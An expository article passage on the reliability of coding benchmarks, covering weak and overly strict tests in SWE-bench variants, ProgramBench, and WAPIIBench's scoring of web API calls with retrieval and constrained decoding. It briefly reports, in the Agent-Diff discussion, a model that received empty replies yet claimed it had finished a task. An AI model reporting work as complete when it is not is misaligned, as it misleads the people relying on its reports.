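The same approach is harder on SWE-bench, where a test has to exercise a whole project. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write extra tests, but they caught wrong patches on only 10 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is more aggressive. It first finds code related to the reference patch that no existing test runs, and writes tests for it. A language model then writes subtly wrong patches that pass all the existing tests, and the system adds tests to catch them.

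The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The harder tasks in SWE-Bench Pro evidently don't have better tests, since scores fell by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 of them, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a clear false pass on a Django task. The task is to change the output of `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to show on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, processes web addresses and has to change to match. The developers' tests check only `escape()`, so a patch that doesn't update `urlize()` still passes.

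The main example from Yu and colleagues is more debatable. The task is to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text, and the reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and still passed, because the original test uses only a text password. The new test also uses other types, such as a number, and rejects these patches. But the request, as the paper summarizes it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so an auditor looking for overly strict tests might well object to the new one.

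Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 where the tests required something specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests before reporting their main results. Without the new tests for those 53 tasks, the benchmark would still reject 1,683 patches, about 15%. Yu and colleagues describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is a share of tasks and doesn't show how many correct patches the new tests reject.

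### Independent estimates

OpenAI has an interest in how people see the benchmarks it audits, because its own models compete on them. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks without its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't check them. He adds that AI companies increasingly advertise scores on internal benchmarks that nobody else can inspect. But OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, so both audits meant admitting its own mistakes. Independent audits would be the best way to test its conclusions.

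Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, used two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, to check whether each task's tests would reject a reasonable correct fix. They counted a task as too strict only if both models flagged it. In a trial on tasks with known answers, the method caught 89% of the tasks that were too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. It then flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. The second figure is less certain because they had no known sound tasks from SWE-Bench Pro to test the method on.

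Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flags by running code. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the disputed requirements in SWE-bench Verified, and the loosened tests still had to fail on the unfixed code and pass on the reference patch. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the FAIL_TO_PASS tests of flagged tasks, 61% passed the loosened tests. Some of these patches are probably wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches pass. When the model loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat their corrected scores as upper limits. The corrections would add 33 to 60 solved tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points, to each of the top 30 entries.

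Strict tests thus lower scores on SWE-bench Verified, and weak tests raise them by a roughly similar amount. The overall scores may be close to correct, but the rankings are not. Strengthening the tests changed the rank of all 30 leading agents, and counting every patch that passed the loosened tests changed the rank of 28.

Other estimates vary with the definition and the set of tasks:

- A 2026 study called PAIChecker, which Aggarwal and Hu cite, found that the pull request didn't match the issue in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. This is well below their own 23%, but a test can be too strict even when the two match.
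- *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection used for training. It counted a test as too strict only after the test had rejected a working alternative fix. Two AI models from different companies agreed on 963 cases, or 43%.
- The company Datacurve took 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and had a language model judge the patches. The tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported rates of 1.1% and 0.3%.

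So the case against SWE-Bench Pro doesn't depend on OpenAI alone. The independent figures for SWE-bench Verified, 13.6% and 23%, are far below 59.4%, but they cover all 500 tasks and fit well with the minimum of 16.4%.

### Repairing the tasks

Some of SWE-Bench Pro's makers have since repaired it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) changed or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the reviews. About half of the 480 had faults in the grading software or the test environment. Another 212, or 29% of the benchmark, had problems in the instructions or tests, a share close to OpenAI's estimate. The engineers also rejected the AI auditors' complaints about 45 tasks, so automated flags need checking too.

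When a test required something the instructions didn't mention, the engineers left the test alone and added the requirement to the instructions. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or the reference patch, then had to solve the task from the new text. In one case, models kept naming a Mac application `Sample.app`, while the test required `Sample`. No system had solved this task before the engineers added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending. Afterward, all five systems tested on it succeeded.

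Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks in the new version (99.4%). It's unclear from this how much faulty tasks affected the earlier 80.3%, because the model is newer and the instructions reveal more. The fixes also predate the models, which may have memorized them. The result does suggest that the sound tasks are now too easy to distinguish the best systems.

Writing new tasks from scratch avoids depending on old pull requests, but their descriptions can still be vague. *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified instructions in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. In two cases it examined closely, every answer passed the official tests, but it was unclear whether they were right.

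### Using the original program as the oracle

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written issue with a working program. The model can run the program and read its documentation but not its source code, and must write new code that behaves the same way. It has no internet access and can use any programming language. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg.

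An AI agent writes the tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording the results. A test is kept only if the original program passes it every time and a dummy program fails it. Suppose the original is a calculator that prints `5` when given `2 + 3`. A test that checks for `5` is kept because the dummy doesn't print it. A test that checks for `6` is dropped because the original fails it, and a test that only checks that the program starts is dropped because the dummy passes it.

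This filter alone wouldn't have prevented the pylint fault, because the test that imports `get_annotation` also passes on the reference patch and fails on the old code. ProgramBench avoids the problem in two other ways. Its tests check only a program's output, such as the text it prints or the files it creates, so the names of its internal functions don't matter. A model that is unsure how the program should handle an input can also try it on the original program. An audit of all 200 tasks found no tests that used undocumented commands or options.

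Under this design, a faithful copy has to reproduce the original's bugs, because the original defines correct behavior. The tests can also miss mistakes, although the median task has 770 of them and they run about as much of the code as the projects' own tests do. *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks from Vetto, a company that builds similar tasks, adds checks for duplicate tests and exploitable tasks after an audit of the released benchmark. Duplicate tests affect partial scores by counting the same behavior more than once.

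Contamination also remains possible, because the original programs are open source. *E2E-SWE* (2026), another benchmark in which models build software from scratch, compared the models' code with the original in runs of 12 tokens. Three Claude models each had 24 to 30 tasks on which more than half of these runs also appeared in the original code. Eight other models had no such tasks.

When ProgramBench came out in May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. According to ProgramBench, a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, so passing 95% of the tests doesn't mean that 95% of the program works.

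## A controlled experiment on web API calls

The pylint test in SWE-bench Verified rejects good patches because it imports a function whose name does not appear in the task. Requiring exact names is fairer for web API calls, because the service publishes the names and a request with the wrong ones will usually fail. Programmers can still write different code that sends the same request, so it makes more sense to run the code and compare the requests than to compare the code itself.

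WAPIIBench, a benchmark that Maninger and colleagues published in September 2025, tests whether language models can write web API calls without being given documentation. It checks each call against both an expected request and the service's OpenAPI document.

### Writing and checking the tasks

The benchmark has 395 tasks, one for every endpoint of four services. There are 174 for Slack (messaging), 167 for Asana (project management), 37 for Google Calendar and 17 for Google Sheets. The researchers first searched GitHub for real code to build on, but the comments in that code rarely explained enough to make a clear task, and the code would not have covered every endpoint.

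The researchers gave the OpenAPI documents to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that could take in two million tokens at once. Slack's document alone has over 20,000 lines. For each endpoint, Gemini wrote a task in English and the request that would solve it. The task had to state every value in the request, apart from the keys and tokens that identify the user.

An automatic check against the OpenAPI documents found nine faulty samples. After correcting these, Maninger and colleagues read all 395 samples. They checked that each task was clear and solvable, that the expected request solved it, and that the task and the request contained the same values. They fixed problems in 58 samples, or 15%. The manual review was necessary because an OpenAPI document can't show whether an English sentence is ambiguous. The researchers acknowledge that some faults may remain, but they don't estimate how many.

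The tasks cover every endpoint, so rarely used endpoints count as much as popular ones. Slack and Asana also supply 86% of the tasks, so the overall scores mostly reflect those two services.

### Capturing a request

One task is to create a secondary calendar in Google Calendar, named "Example Calendar" and set to the time zone America/Los_Angeles. The correct endpoint is `POST /calendars`. The request body can contain a `summary` (the calendar's title) and a `timeZone`. The optional query parameter `prettyPrint` adds line breaks and indentation to the response.

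The prompt contains the name of the API, the task and some general instructions, such as to leave out unnecessary parameters. It ends with unfinished JavaScript code that uses Axios, a popular library for sending requests. There are two versions of this code. In the first, the model has to find the endpoint. In the second, the code already includes the endpoint, and the model only has to add the arguments, which are the named values sent with the request. Here are both versions, with `BASE` in place of the address of Google's service:

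```javascript
// Endpoint to be found
axios.

// Endpoint given
axios.post('BASE/calendars',
```

A correct answer would complete the call like this:

```javascript
axios.post('BASE/calendars', {
  summary: 'Example Calendar',
  timeZone: 'America/Los_Angeles'
});
```

With valid credentials, this code would normally create a calendar. WAPIIBench runs it with a mock, a stand-in for the real service, which intercepts the request before it leaves the computer. The researchers therefore don't need a Google account, and no data is at risk if a model writes a call that deletes something. The benchmark also cuts off anything the model wrote after the call, because models often don't stop in time. The mock records the request as structured data:

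```json
{
  "method": "post",
  "url": "BASE/calendars",
  "data": {
    "summary": "Example Calendar",
    "timeZone": "America/Los_Angeles"
  }
}
```

The benchmark compares each part of this record with the expected request and checks the record against the OpenAPI document. Here is how it would score four invented answers:

| Answer | Legal? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Puts `timeZone` first and uses double quotes | Yes | Yes |
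| B. Leaves out `timeZone` | Yes | No |
| C. Writes `name` instead of `summary` | No | No |
| D. Leaves out the closing bracket | No request to check | No |

Answer A differs from the code above but produces the same request. Answer B is legal because the time zone is optional, but the new calendar might have the wrong one. Answer C uses an argument that the OpenAPI document doesn't define, and answer D isn't valid JavaScript, so it never runs.

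### Measuring partly correct answers

The main score is the share of correct answers, which is one in four here. WAPIIBench also reports the precision and recall of the arguments to show how close the incorrect answers came. Precision is the share of an answer's arguments that belong in the request. Recall is the share of the expected arguments that the answer includes. Answer B has a precision of 1, because its only argument belongs in the request, and a recall of 0.5, because it includes one of the two expected arguments. Answer C scores 0.5 on both. A separate metric measures the share of correctly named arguments that also have the right value.

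Answer D has no arguments to measure because it didn't run. The benchmark therefore calculates each rate twice, once over all tasks and once over only the executable answers. In this example, 25% of all answers are correct, compared with 33% of the executable ones. Across the three executable answers, average precision is 0.83 and average recall is 0.67.

Maninger and colleagues explain the need for both rates with a hypothetical model that always picks the right endpoint but makes a syntax error in half its answers. Its rate of correct endpoints over all tasks would be only 50%. Similarly, one of the models they tested, DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion parameters (7B), gave the right URL in 35% of all tasks but in 62% of its executable answers.

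Rates over executable answers can be misleading too. The smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model gave the right URL in 67% of its executable answers, but only three of its answers were executable.

### Results for models from 2024 and earlier

Maninger and colleagues tested 21 open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. Each gave one answer per task, always choosing the most likely next token. The table shows the share of all tasks that some of them solved:

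| Model | Endpoint to be found | Endpoint given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 63% |
| Code Llama (70B) | 30% | 40% |
| StarCoder2 (15B) | 26% | 25% |
| CodeT5+ (16B) | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32B) | 0% | 38% |

Code Llama (70B) was the best open model in both setups, but larger models weren't always better. When given the endpoint, the 7B version of Code Llama solved 23% of tasks and the 13B version only 12%.

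Qwen2.5-Coder's score of zero is weak evidence of how well it knows APIs, because models in this family mostly refused to continue the code after `axios.`, so almost none of their answers ran. The two Llama 3.1 models also scored zero, because they skipped the HTTP method. When the code already contained the endpoint, nearly all of these models' answers ran, and Qwen2.5-Coder (32B) came second among the open models.

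The open models were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. GPT-4o was also trained to follow instructions, so part of its lead may come from following the prompt better.

Finding the endpoint is only part of the difficulty. GPT-4o gave the right URL in 78% of tasks and a fully correct request in 60%. When it had the right URL, it therefore got the rest of the request right about 77% of the time, the same as its score with the endpoint given. The corresponding figures for Code Llama (70B) are also close, at 42% and 40%.

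StarCoder2 (15B), by contrast, completed 43% of the requests for which it had found the right URL, but only 25% when it was given every endpoint. The endpoints it can recall are probably also the ones whose arguments it knows. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar explanation in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*. A model can choose a familiar endpoint when it has to find one itself, but an endpoint it is given may be unfamiliar.

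The models did best on the HTTP method, which most open models got right in over 80% of their executable answers. This is unsurprising, since GET and POST cover 90% of the tasks. When Code Llama (70B) had to find the endpoint, its argument precision was 0.75 and its recall was 0.69, so it was somewhat more likely to omit an argument than to add a wrong one. Maninger and colleagues warn that precision may be inflated because most endpoints require the same `Authorization` header, which models can easily predict.

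Scores also varied by service. When it had to find the endpoint itself, GPT-4o solved 89% of the Google Calendar tasks but 56% to 59% for each of the other services. StarCoder2 (15B) solved 46% of the Calendar tasks and 13% of the Slack tasks for which it produced executable code. Maninger and colleagues think scores varied because some APIs are more common than others in the training data.

Gemini 1.5 Pro also took the test, but the researchers left it out of their comparison because it had written the tasks. It solved only 45% of them when it had to find the endpoint and 61% when the endpoint was given. When it wrote the tasks with access to the documents, at least 83% of its samples needed no correction. Writing a task is different from solving one, but the gap suggests that the low scores largely reflect gaps in memory. The benchmark is meant to test knowledge of APIs, so remembering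 an API isn't cheating here, whereas remembering a patch in SWE-bench would be.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

The 2026 follow-up by Maninger and colleagues includes a second run on the same tasks, after small changes to the prompt and the grading software. Some scores changed a lot:

| Model and setup | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, endpoint to be found | 60% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, endpoint given | 77% | 59% |
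| Code Llama (7B), endpoint given | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (14B), endpoint given | 37% | 47% |

The follow-up attributes what it calls small deviations to these adjustments, but GPT-4o's score fell 18 points, and the share of its answers with undefined arguments rose from 9% to 31%. It isn't clear which adjustment was responsible, or whether OpenAI had updated the model between the two runs. The 77% therefore applies only to one prompt and one version of the software, and a different prompt might change the ranking. In the second run, GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4o, scoring 63% with the endpoint given.

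The follow-up again tested only models from 2024 and earlier. There appears to be no published WAPIIBench result for a current model.

### Legal calls that do the wrong thing

In the original run, between 14% and 39% of the URLs in the open models' executable answers did not exist in the OpenAPI document. GPT-4o invented 9% of its URLs. Other wrong URLs did exist but were wrong for the task:

| Model | Right URL | Real but wrong URL | Invented URL |
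|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Code Llama (70B) | 72% | 13% | 15% |
| StarCoder2 (15B) | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| CodeT5+ (16B) | 32% | 29% | 39% |

The difference between the last two columns matters to a programmer because a call to an invented URL usually fails with an error, while a call to a real one may change or delete the wrong thing.

When the models were given the endpoint, the check against the OpenAPI document missed many wrong answers. It found illegal arguments in 23% of Code Llama (70B)'s executable answers. Used alone, it would have accepted the other 77%, though only 40% were correct. It would have accepted 91% of GPT-4o's answers, though only 77% were correct. A stricter validator might do somewhat better. According to the follow-up, this metric counts answers with parameters that the document doesn't define, so it may miss an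 answer that omits a required one.

### Requests that work but don't match

WAPIIBench accepts any code that produces the expected request, but the request must match exactly. If a model solves the calendar task correctly but adds `prettyPrint: true` as a query parameter, the benchmark counts the answer as wrong, even though Google would create the same calendar and send back a more readable reply.

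Asana has a similar parameter, `opt_pretty`, which works with every endpoint. The prompt tells models not to add unnecessary parameters, so a model that adds this one ignores an instruction but can still do the task. When models were given the endpoint, unnecessary arguments made up 1% of the arguments GPT-4o wrote and 3% to 8% of those the open models wrote. An answer with even one unnecessary argument counts as wrong, so harmless additions may have lowered the open models' scores by a few points. Other unnecessary arguments could do harm by changing what the service does or which results it returns.

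GPT-4o's results for Google Calendar suggest another way that nearly equivalent requests can fail. When the model had to find the endpoint itself, it gave the right URL and arguments in all 37 tasks but the wrong HTTP method in four, though each method was legal for its URL. The benchmark has four Calendar tasks that require PATCH, which changes part of an item, and four that require PUT, which replaces the whole item, so the model probably confused the two. Sometimes the two have the same effect, but using PUT to rename a calendar could also erase its description.

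The original prompt may also have caused some mismatches. It didn't specify which form of authentication to use if a service accepts several, or that the URL must start with `https`. The 2026 version has an instruction for each.

One way to avoid these problems is to check what the code changed in the service. For *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built working copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file-storage service Box and the project-management service Linear. They compare each copy's database before and after a model's code runs. For the calendar task, such a test could require one new calendar with the right name and time zone, and no other changes. An answer with `prettyPrint` would pass, but one that also deleted an old calendar would fail.

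This is a better test of whether a model has completed a task, but it takes much more work to build. The copies have to respond like the real services, and each task needs its own starting data and list of expected changes. *Agent-Diff* covers 108 endpoints. WAPIIBench can easily cover 395 because its mock only records requests and doesn't need to imitate the service.

### Errors and gaps in OpenAPI documents

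The line between legal and illegal calls is only as reliable as the OpenAPI document. Maninger and colleagues found and fixed several errors in the documents they used. They also had to give Gemini extra instructions for Slack, because Slack's API had changed in ways that the document didn't reflect.

In *OASIS*, Mazhar, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured such errors more systematically. They built a program that sends requests to a running service to test individual claims about it, such as whether an endpoint exists or a parameter is required. They compared its verdicts with existing OpenAPI documents for 18 open-source services and found disagreements on 117 claims. A reviewer who didn't know which verdict came from the program and which from the document found the document wrong in 107 of these cases.

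The documents matched the program on another 6,899 claims, so the 107 errors are about 1.5% of the claims that both covered. A check of 100 of these matches found three more mistakes.

Missing information may be the larger problem. Mazhar and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 228 endpoints missing from developers' own documents. One of the documents they used, for the CTFd platform, leaves out 79 of the service's 215 endpoints, so a validator would reject calls to any of those 79.

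Similarly, a reviewer in their own study examined 26 endpoints in NodeBB, a program for running online forums. The endpoints seemed to be invented because they weren't in the program's list, but 22 were real. The services in WAPIIBench are larger and their documentation may be more complete, but nobody seems to have tested whether any of the "invented" URLs work.

Some rules appear in the document only as English text, which a validator can't check. In the Google Calendar document, the `timeZone` field accepts any text, and only its description requires a standard name such as `Europe/Zurich`. A request with `timeZone: 'Los Angeles time'` would therefore count as legal. Maninger and colleagues give another example from the same API, the `maxResults` limit of 250 results per page. This limit appears only in the description, although the OpenAPI format allows a formal maximum.

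WAPIIBench would still mark both requests wrong if the task called for different values, because neither would match the expected request. The missing rules matter more when the OpenAPI document is the only check.

### What happens after the request

WAPIIBench doesn't test what the code does with the service's reply. A real program may have to read an ID from one reply and use it in the next request, ask for further pages of results, or deal with an error. Maninger and colleagues left this out so they could score the answers automatically. They argue that the omission doesn't interfere with studying what models remember about APIs. Their tasks include few optional parameters and supply the necessary values, though these are often placeholders. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to real programming tasks.

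*Agent-Diff* tests much more of this work. Its 224 tasks need at least 5.3 calls on average, and in 66% of them the model has to look up IDs or similar details itself. The model can also see each reply and try again. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect files in a Box "hub", a feature for sharing content. Without documentation, it tried an older feature called Collections, got empty replies and still reported that it had finished, so a model's final message can't replace checking the service.

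Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models, all newer than those in WAPIIBench. Without documentation, DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, completing 76% of the tasks, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, with 29%. The tasks are longer, but the models can learn from error messages, so these figures aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 60%. They show that some newer models can work with web APIs fairly well without documentation when they can correct their mistakes.

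A model can't have learned about endpoints that didn't exist when it was trained. Box introduced its API for hubs in July 2025, after the training data of most of the nine models ended. Giving the models the relevant documentation raised their average score by 19.0 points on hub tasks but only 3.4 points on other Box tasks, on a 100-point scale that gives partial credit.

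## Experiments that supply or enforce the specification

A model may fail a WAPIIBench task because it doesn't know the API, because it knows the API but writes code that doesn't run, or because it fills in the request badly even when given all the right names. A score of 30% doesn't measure how common each problem is. Maninger and colleagues designed the benchmark to test what models remember. In a July 2026 follow-up, they gave the models two kinds of help from the OpenAPI documents and measured how much the scores improved.

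Retrieval puts relevant parts of the document into the prompt, where the model can use or ignore them. Constrained decoding stops the model from writing names that the document doesn't define, without showing it the document. The researchers tested 24 open models with neither method, with each method alone, and with both. The tasks were the original 395 and 28 new ones based on real code.

### Retrieval

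The retrieval program first splits an OpenAPI document into chunks, one for each endpoint. A parameter's description is useless if the reader can't tell which endpoint it belongs to, so each chunk contains the endpoint's complete documentation. For the room-booking service invented earlier, a chunk in the follow-up's compact format would look roughly like this:

```
// GET /rooms
// List the rooms that are free on a given day
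type GetRoomsRequest = {
  query: {
    date: string
    seats?: number // Smallest number of seats the room must have
  }
}
```

An embedding model then makes up to five vectors for each chunk, some from the path and description alone and others with the parameters or reply format added. When a task comes in, the program turns its text into a vector and finds the five chunks with the closest vectors. It puts them at the start of the prompt and cuts off anything beyond 8,000 characters.

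The closest chunk described the right endpoint in 75.7% of the 395 tasks, and at least one of the five chunks did in 95.2%. In the remaining tasks, about 19, the model still had to rely on memory.

### Constrained decoding

For constrained decoding, a program translates the OpenAPI document into regular expressions, which are patterns that define the permitted strings of characters. Here is a simplified one for the same endpoint, with `BASE` in place of the address:

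```
axios\.get\('BASE/rooms', \{ params: \{ date: '[^']*'(, seats: [0-9]+)? \} \}\)
```

The part `[^']*` allows any text without a quotation mark, and `[0-9]+` allows any whole number. The question mark makes `seats` optional, but `date` is required. The follow-up's real patterns are much more complex because they also allow different orders, spacing and quotation marks.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The program adds each candidate to the code so far and checks whether the result could still be extended to fit the pattern. If not, the program sets that token's probability to zero. The model then continues with the most likely remaining token.

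Suppose the task is again to find a room for eight people on 10 March 2027. The table shows four steps, treating each name or date as a single token:

| Code so far ends with | Most likely token | Permitted? | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| `'BASE/` | `free-rooms` | No | `rooms` |
| `params: { ` | `day` | No | `date` |
| `date: '` | `2027-10-03` | Yes | `2027-10-03` |
| `2027-10-03', ` | `capacity` | No | `seats` |

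The result is `axios.get('BASE/rooms', { params: { date: '2027-10-03', seats: 8 } })`. The constraints have corrected three names, but the model has swapped the day and the month, which the pattern can't detect. The follow-up's constraints also enforce data types but not limits such as a minimum value, so they would allow `seats: 0`.

The researchers' unoptimized checker slowed one model from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10. They point out that existing software can do the same job with almost no delay.

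### Average gains

For each model, the researchers calculated the relative change in its share of correct answers, then averaged these changes. They left out models that started at zero, because a relative change from zero is undefined. The table also gives average scores calculated from the follow-up's appendix. These cover the same 16 models in every row when the models had to find the endpoint, and the same 23 when they were given it.

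| Help | Endpoint to be found: average change | Average score | Endpoint given: average change | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12% | – | 26% |
| Retrieval | +100% | 20% | −3% | 25% |
| Constraints | +209% | 32% | +143% | 57% |
| Both | +332% | 39% | +111% | 48% |

The large percentage gains partly reflect low starting scores. With both kinds of help, StarCoder (1B) rose from 3% to 46%, a relative gain of 1,308%. StarCoder2 (15B) rose from 25% to 63%, a relative gain of only 152%, though it solved nearly as many extra tasks.

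For tasks where models had to find the endpoint, the follow-up's text gives average scores of 13% without help and 28% with constraints, but the averages cover different models. Without the constraints, seven models wrote no code that ran. Only the 28% includes them, so the comparison understates how much the other models improved.

The average changes for retrieval include one extra model, Code Llama (34B), which couldn't use constrained decoding because of a bug. Leaving it out makes little difference. The average gain of 100% depends more on CodeT5+ (6B), which fell from 4% to zero. Without it, the average gain is 113%.

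### Finding the endpoint and filling in the request

The appendix also shows what kinds of mistakes each method prevented. These are averages for the same 16 models when they had to find the endpoint, as shares of all tasks:

| Help | Right endpoint | Real but wrong endpoint | Invented endpoint | Code didn't run | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 22% | 31% | 8% | 12% |
| Retrieval | 72% | 8% | 6% | 15% | 20% |
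| Constraints | 45% | 36% | 0% | 19% | 32% |

Retrieval nearly doubled the share of answers with the right endpoint, so missing knowledge was a large part of the problem. Of the answers with the right endpoint, only 28% were fully correct, compared with 32% without retrieval. Most models could find the right endpoint in the documentation but still got something else in the request wrong.

Constraints, by contrast, helped only a little with finding the endpoint, but 71% of the answers with the right endpoint were now fully correct. Models often get an argument's purpose roughly right but its exact name wrong, and the constraints limit them to real names.

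The constraints also eliminated invented endpoints, as intended, but the share of answers that used a real endpoint that was wrong for the task rose from 22% to 36%. When a model can't identify the right endpoint, the constraints make it choose another one that exists. For a user, a call to the wrong endpoint can be worse than a call that fails.

More answers also failed to run. The researchers suggest that blocking a model's preferred tokens can push it into continuations it handles badly. They consider this a minor problem in a code editor, which can discard a broken suggestion and request another.

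### Zero scores caused by format

Five Qwen2.5-Coder models and both Llama 3.1 models again scored zero when they had to find the endpoint, because none of their code ran. Retrieval gave them information about the API, which didn't help because their problem was the format.

| Model | Endpoint to be found, no help | With retrieval | With constraints | With both | Endpoint given, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
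| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 0% | 0% | 34% | 46% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (14B) | 0% | 0% | 19% | 34% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0% | 0% | 23% | 42% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0% | 0% | 32% | 47% | 30% |

Without help, Qwen2.5-Coder (14B) scored zero when it had to find the endpoint but beat every other open model when the endpoint was given.

The scores with constraints don't measure knowledge alone either, because the constraints enforce both valid JavaScript and real API names. Separating the two effects would require another test in which the constraints enforce only the syntax and the model can still invent endpoints.

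Output format also affected which models the researchers chose. They avoided models trained to follow instructions because these tend to introduce their code with a sentence or repeat the starter code, which makes their answers hard to extract automatically.

### Needless parameters

Retrieval did not help on average when the models already had the endpoint. The researchers attribute this to models using the documentation as a list of things to include. For example, `opt_pretty` appears in every chunk of Asana's documentation, so a prompt with five chunks contains it five times, and many models added it to their calls.

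For StarCoder2 (15B), the share of unnecessary arguments rose from 6% to 19%, although its score improved slightly. For GPT-4o mini, the share rose from 1% to 9%, and the share of correct answers fell from 63% to 33%. Some of the answers no longer counted as correct would probably work, because an unnecessary parameter like `opt_pretty` does no harm. Retrieval may therefore be more useful in practice than these scores suggest.

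Needless parameters don't explain every drop. When Code Llama (13B) had to find the endpoint, it chose the right one 50% of the time without retrieval and 86% with it, but its fully correct answers fell from 18% to 4%. Unexpected arguments became less common with retrieval. The bigger change was in the values, which were right for 78% of correctly named arguments without retrieval and only 60% with it. The follow-up doesn't explain this.

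Adding retrieval to constraints had a similar drawback. It raised the average score when the model had to find the endpoint but lowered it from 57% to 48% when the endpoint was given. The constraints can't block needless parameters, because the OpenAPI document permits them.

### When every call is legal

Checking code against an OpenAPI document is useful when the model is free to break the document's rules, because an invented parameter is a sign that the model doesn't know the API. If the same document also restricts what the model can write, the code will pass whether or not the model knows the API. The zero rate of illegal calls therefore shows that the researchers translated the documents into patterns correctly, but it doesn't measure how well the models know the APIs.

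With the endpoint given and the constraints applied, every runnable answer from all 23 models used only defined parameters. Yet the share of those answers that were correct ranged from 18% for Code Llama (7B) to 86% for Code Llama (70B). A benchmark that checked only for undefined parameters would rank these two models equally. WAPIIBench separates them because it also compares each answer with an expected request, which was specified independently of the constraints.

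Constraints also prevent the model from writing valid calls that the document omits or describes incorrectly. Someone can overrule a validator that wrongly rejects a call to an undocumented endpoint, but a constrained model can't write the call at all. With the incomplete CTFd document mentioned earlier, more than a third of the service's endpoints would be unavailable to the model.

The researchers couldn't constrain GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders the necessary access, so some comparisons are uneven. When the endpoint was given, Code Llama (70B) scored 72% with constraints, and GPT-4o scored 59% without them. When the models had to find the endpoint, DeepSeek-Coder (33B) was the best open model with both retrieval and constraints, at 67%, and GPT-4o scored 66% with retrieval alone.

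### Tasks from real code

The original tasks come with almost no surrounding code. To get more realistic tasks, the researchers took 277 JavaScript files from GitHub that use the Axios library. Only 18 were suitable, and they yielded 28 tasks for 11 APIs, including GitHub, Instagram and YouTube. The researchers wrote the task descriptions and expected requests by hand. They removed addresses and similar calls that would have revealed the answer but kept the rest of the code before the call, up to 163 lines.

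Without help, the open models that produced runnable code solved an average of 47% of these tasks when they had to find the endpoint and 55% when it was given. The researchers think these scores are higher because the tasks represent common uses of well-known APIs, which appear often in training data. The files were also public, so some models may have trained on the code that the tasks came from. Some tasks that give the endpoint are also very easy, because the model only has to close the bracket.

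Retrieval barely changed the averages. The reported gains from constraints were 69% and 18%, but the first figure depends heavily on a few models that had trouble with the format. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) went from 7% to 64%, which counts as a gain of 800%. Among the 15 models whose code had already run in at least 89% of tasks, the average score was 56% without constraints and 55% with them.

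Each task is worth 3.6 percentage points here, so small changes mean little. Still, these results give less reason to use constrained decoding for popular endpoints with a model that already writes valid code, although the researchers recommend it unconditionally for web API calls.

### Models that look things up

The follow-up gave its older models a single attempt at each task. Programmers now often use agents, which can search the documentation and test their own code. Banna reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents account for nearly 40% of the traffic to the documentation of Stripe, a payments company. A test of what a model remembers about an API is less relevant to work done by agents.

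Pysklo and colleagues ran their nine newer models on *Agent-Diff* with and without documentation in the prompt. Documentation for the right service raised the average share of completed tasks by 7.0 points. The gain was 14.0 points for Box but 0.5 for Slack.

The effect of the documentation was clearest in the two best models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Devstral, whose scores rose by about 31 points on tasks that used Box's new hubs feature and fell by one or two points on other Box tasks. The models could evidently use an unfamiliar API once they had a description of it, so their low scores on hub tasks without the documentation were mostly due to missing knowledge.

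Documentation also lowered some scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 11.9 points lower on Calendar tasks when given the Calendar documentation. When the prompt contained the documentation for all four services, the average score on Linear tasks was 4.0 points lower than with no documentation, although Linear's documentation alone had raised it slightly.

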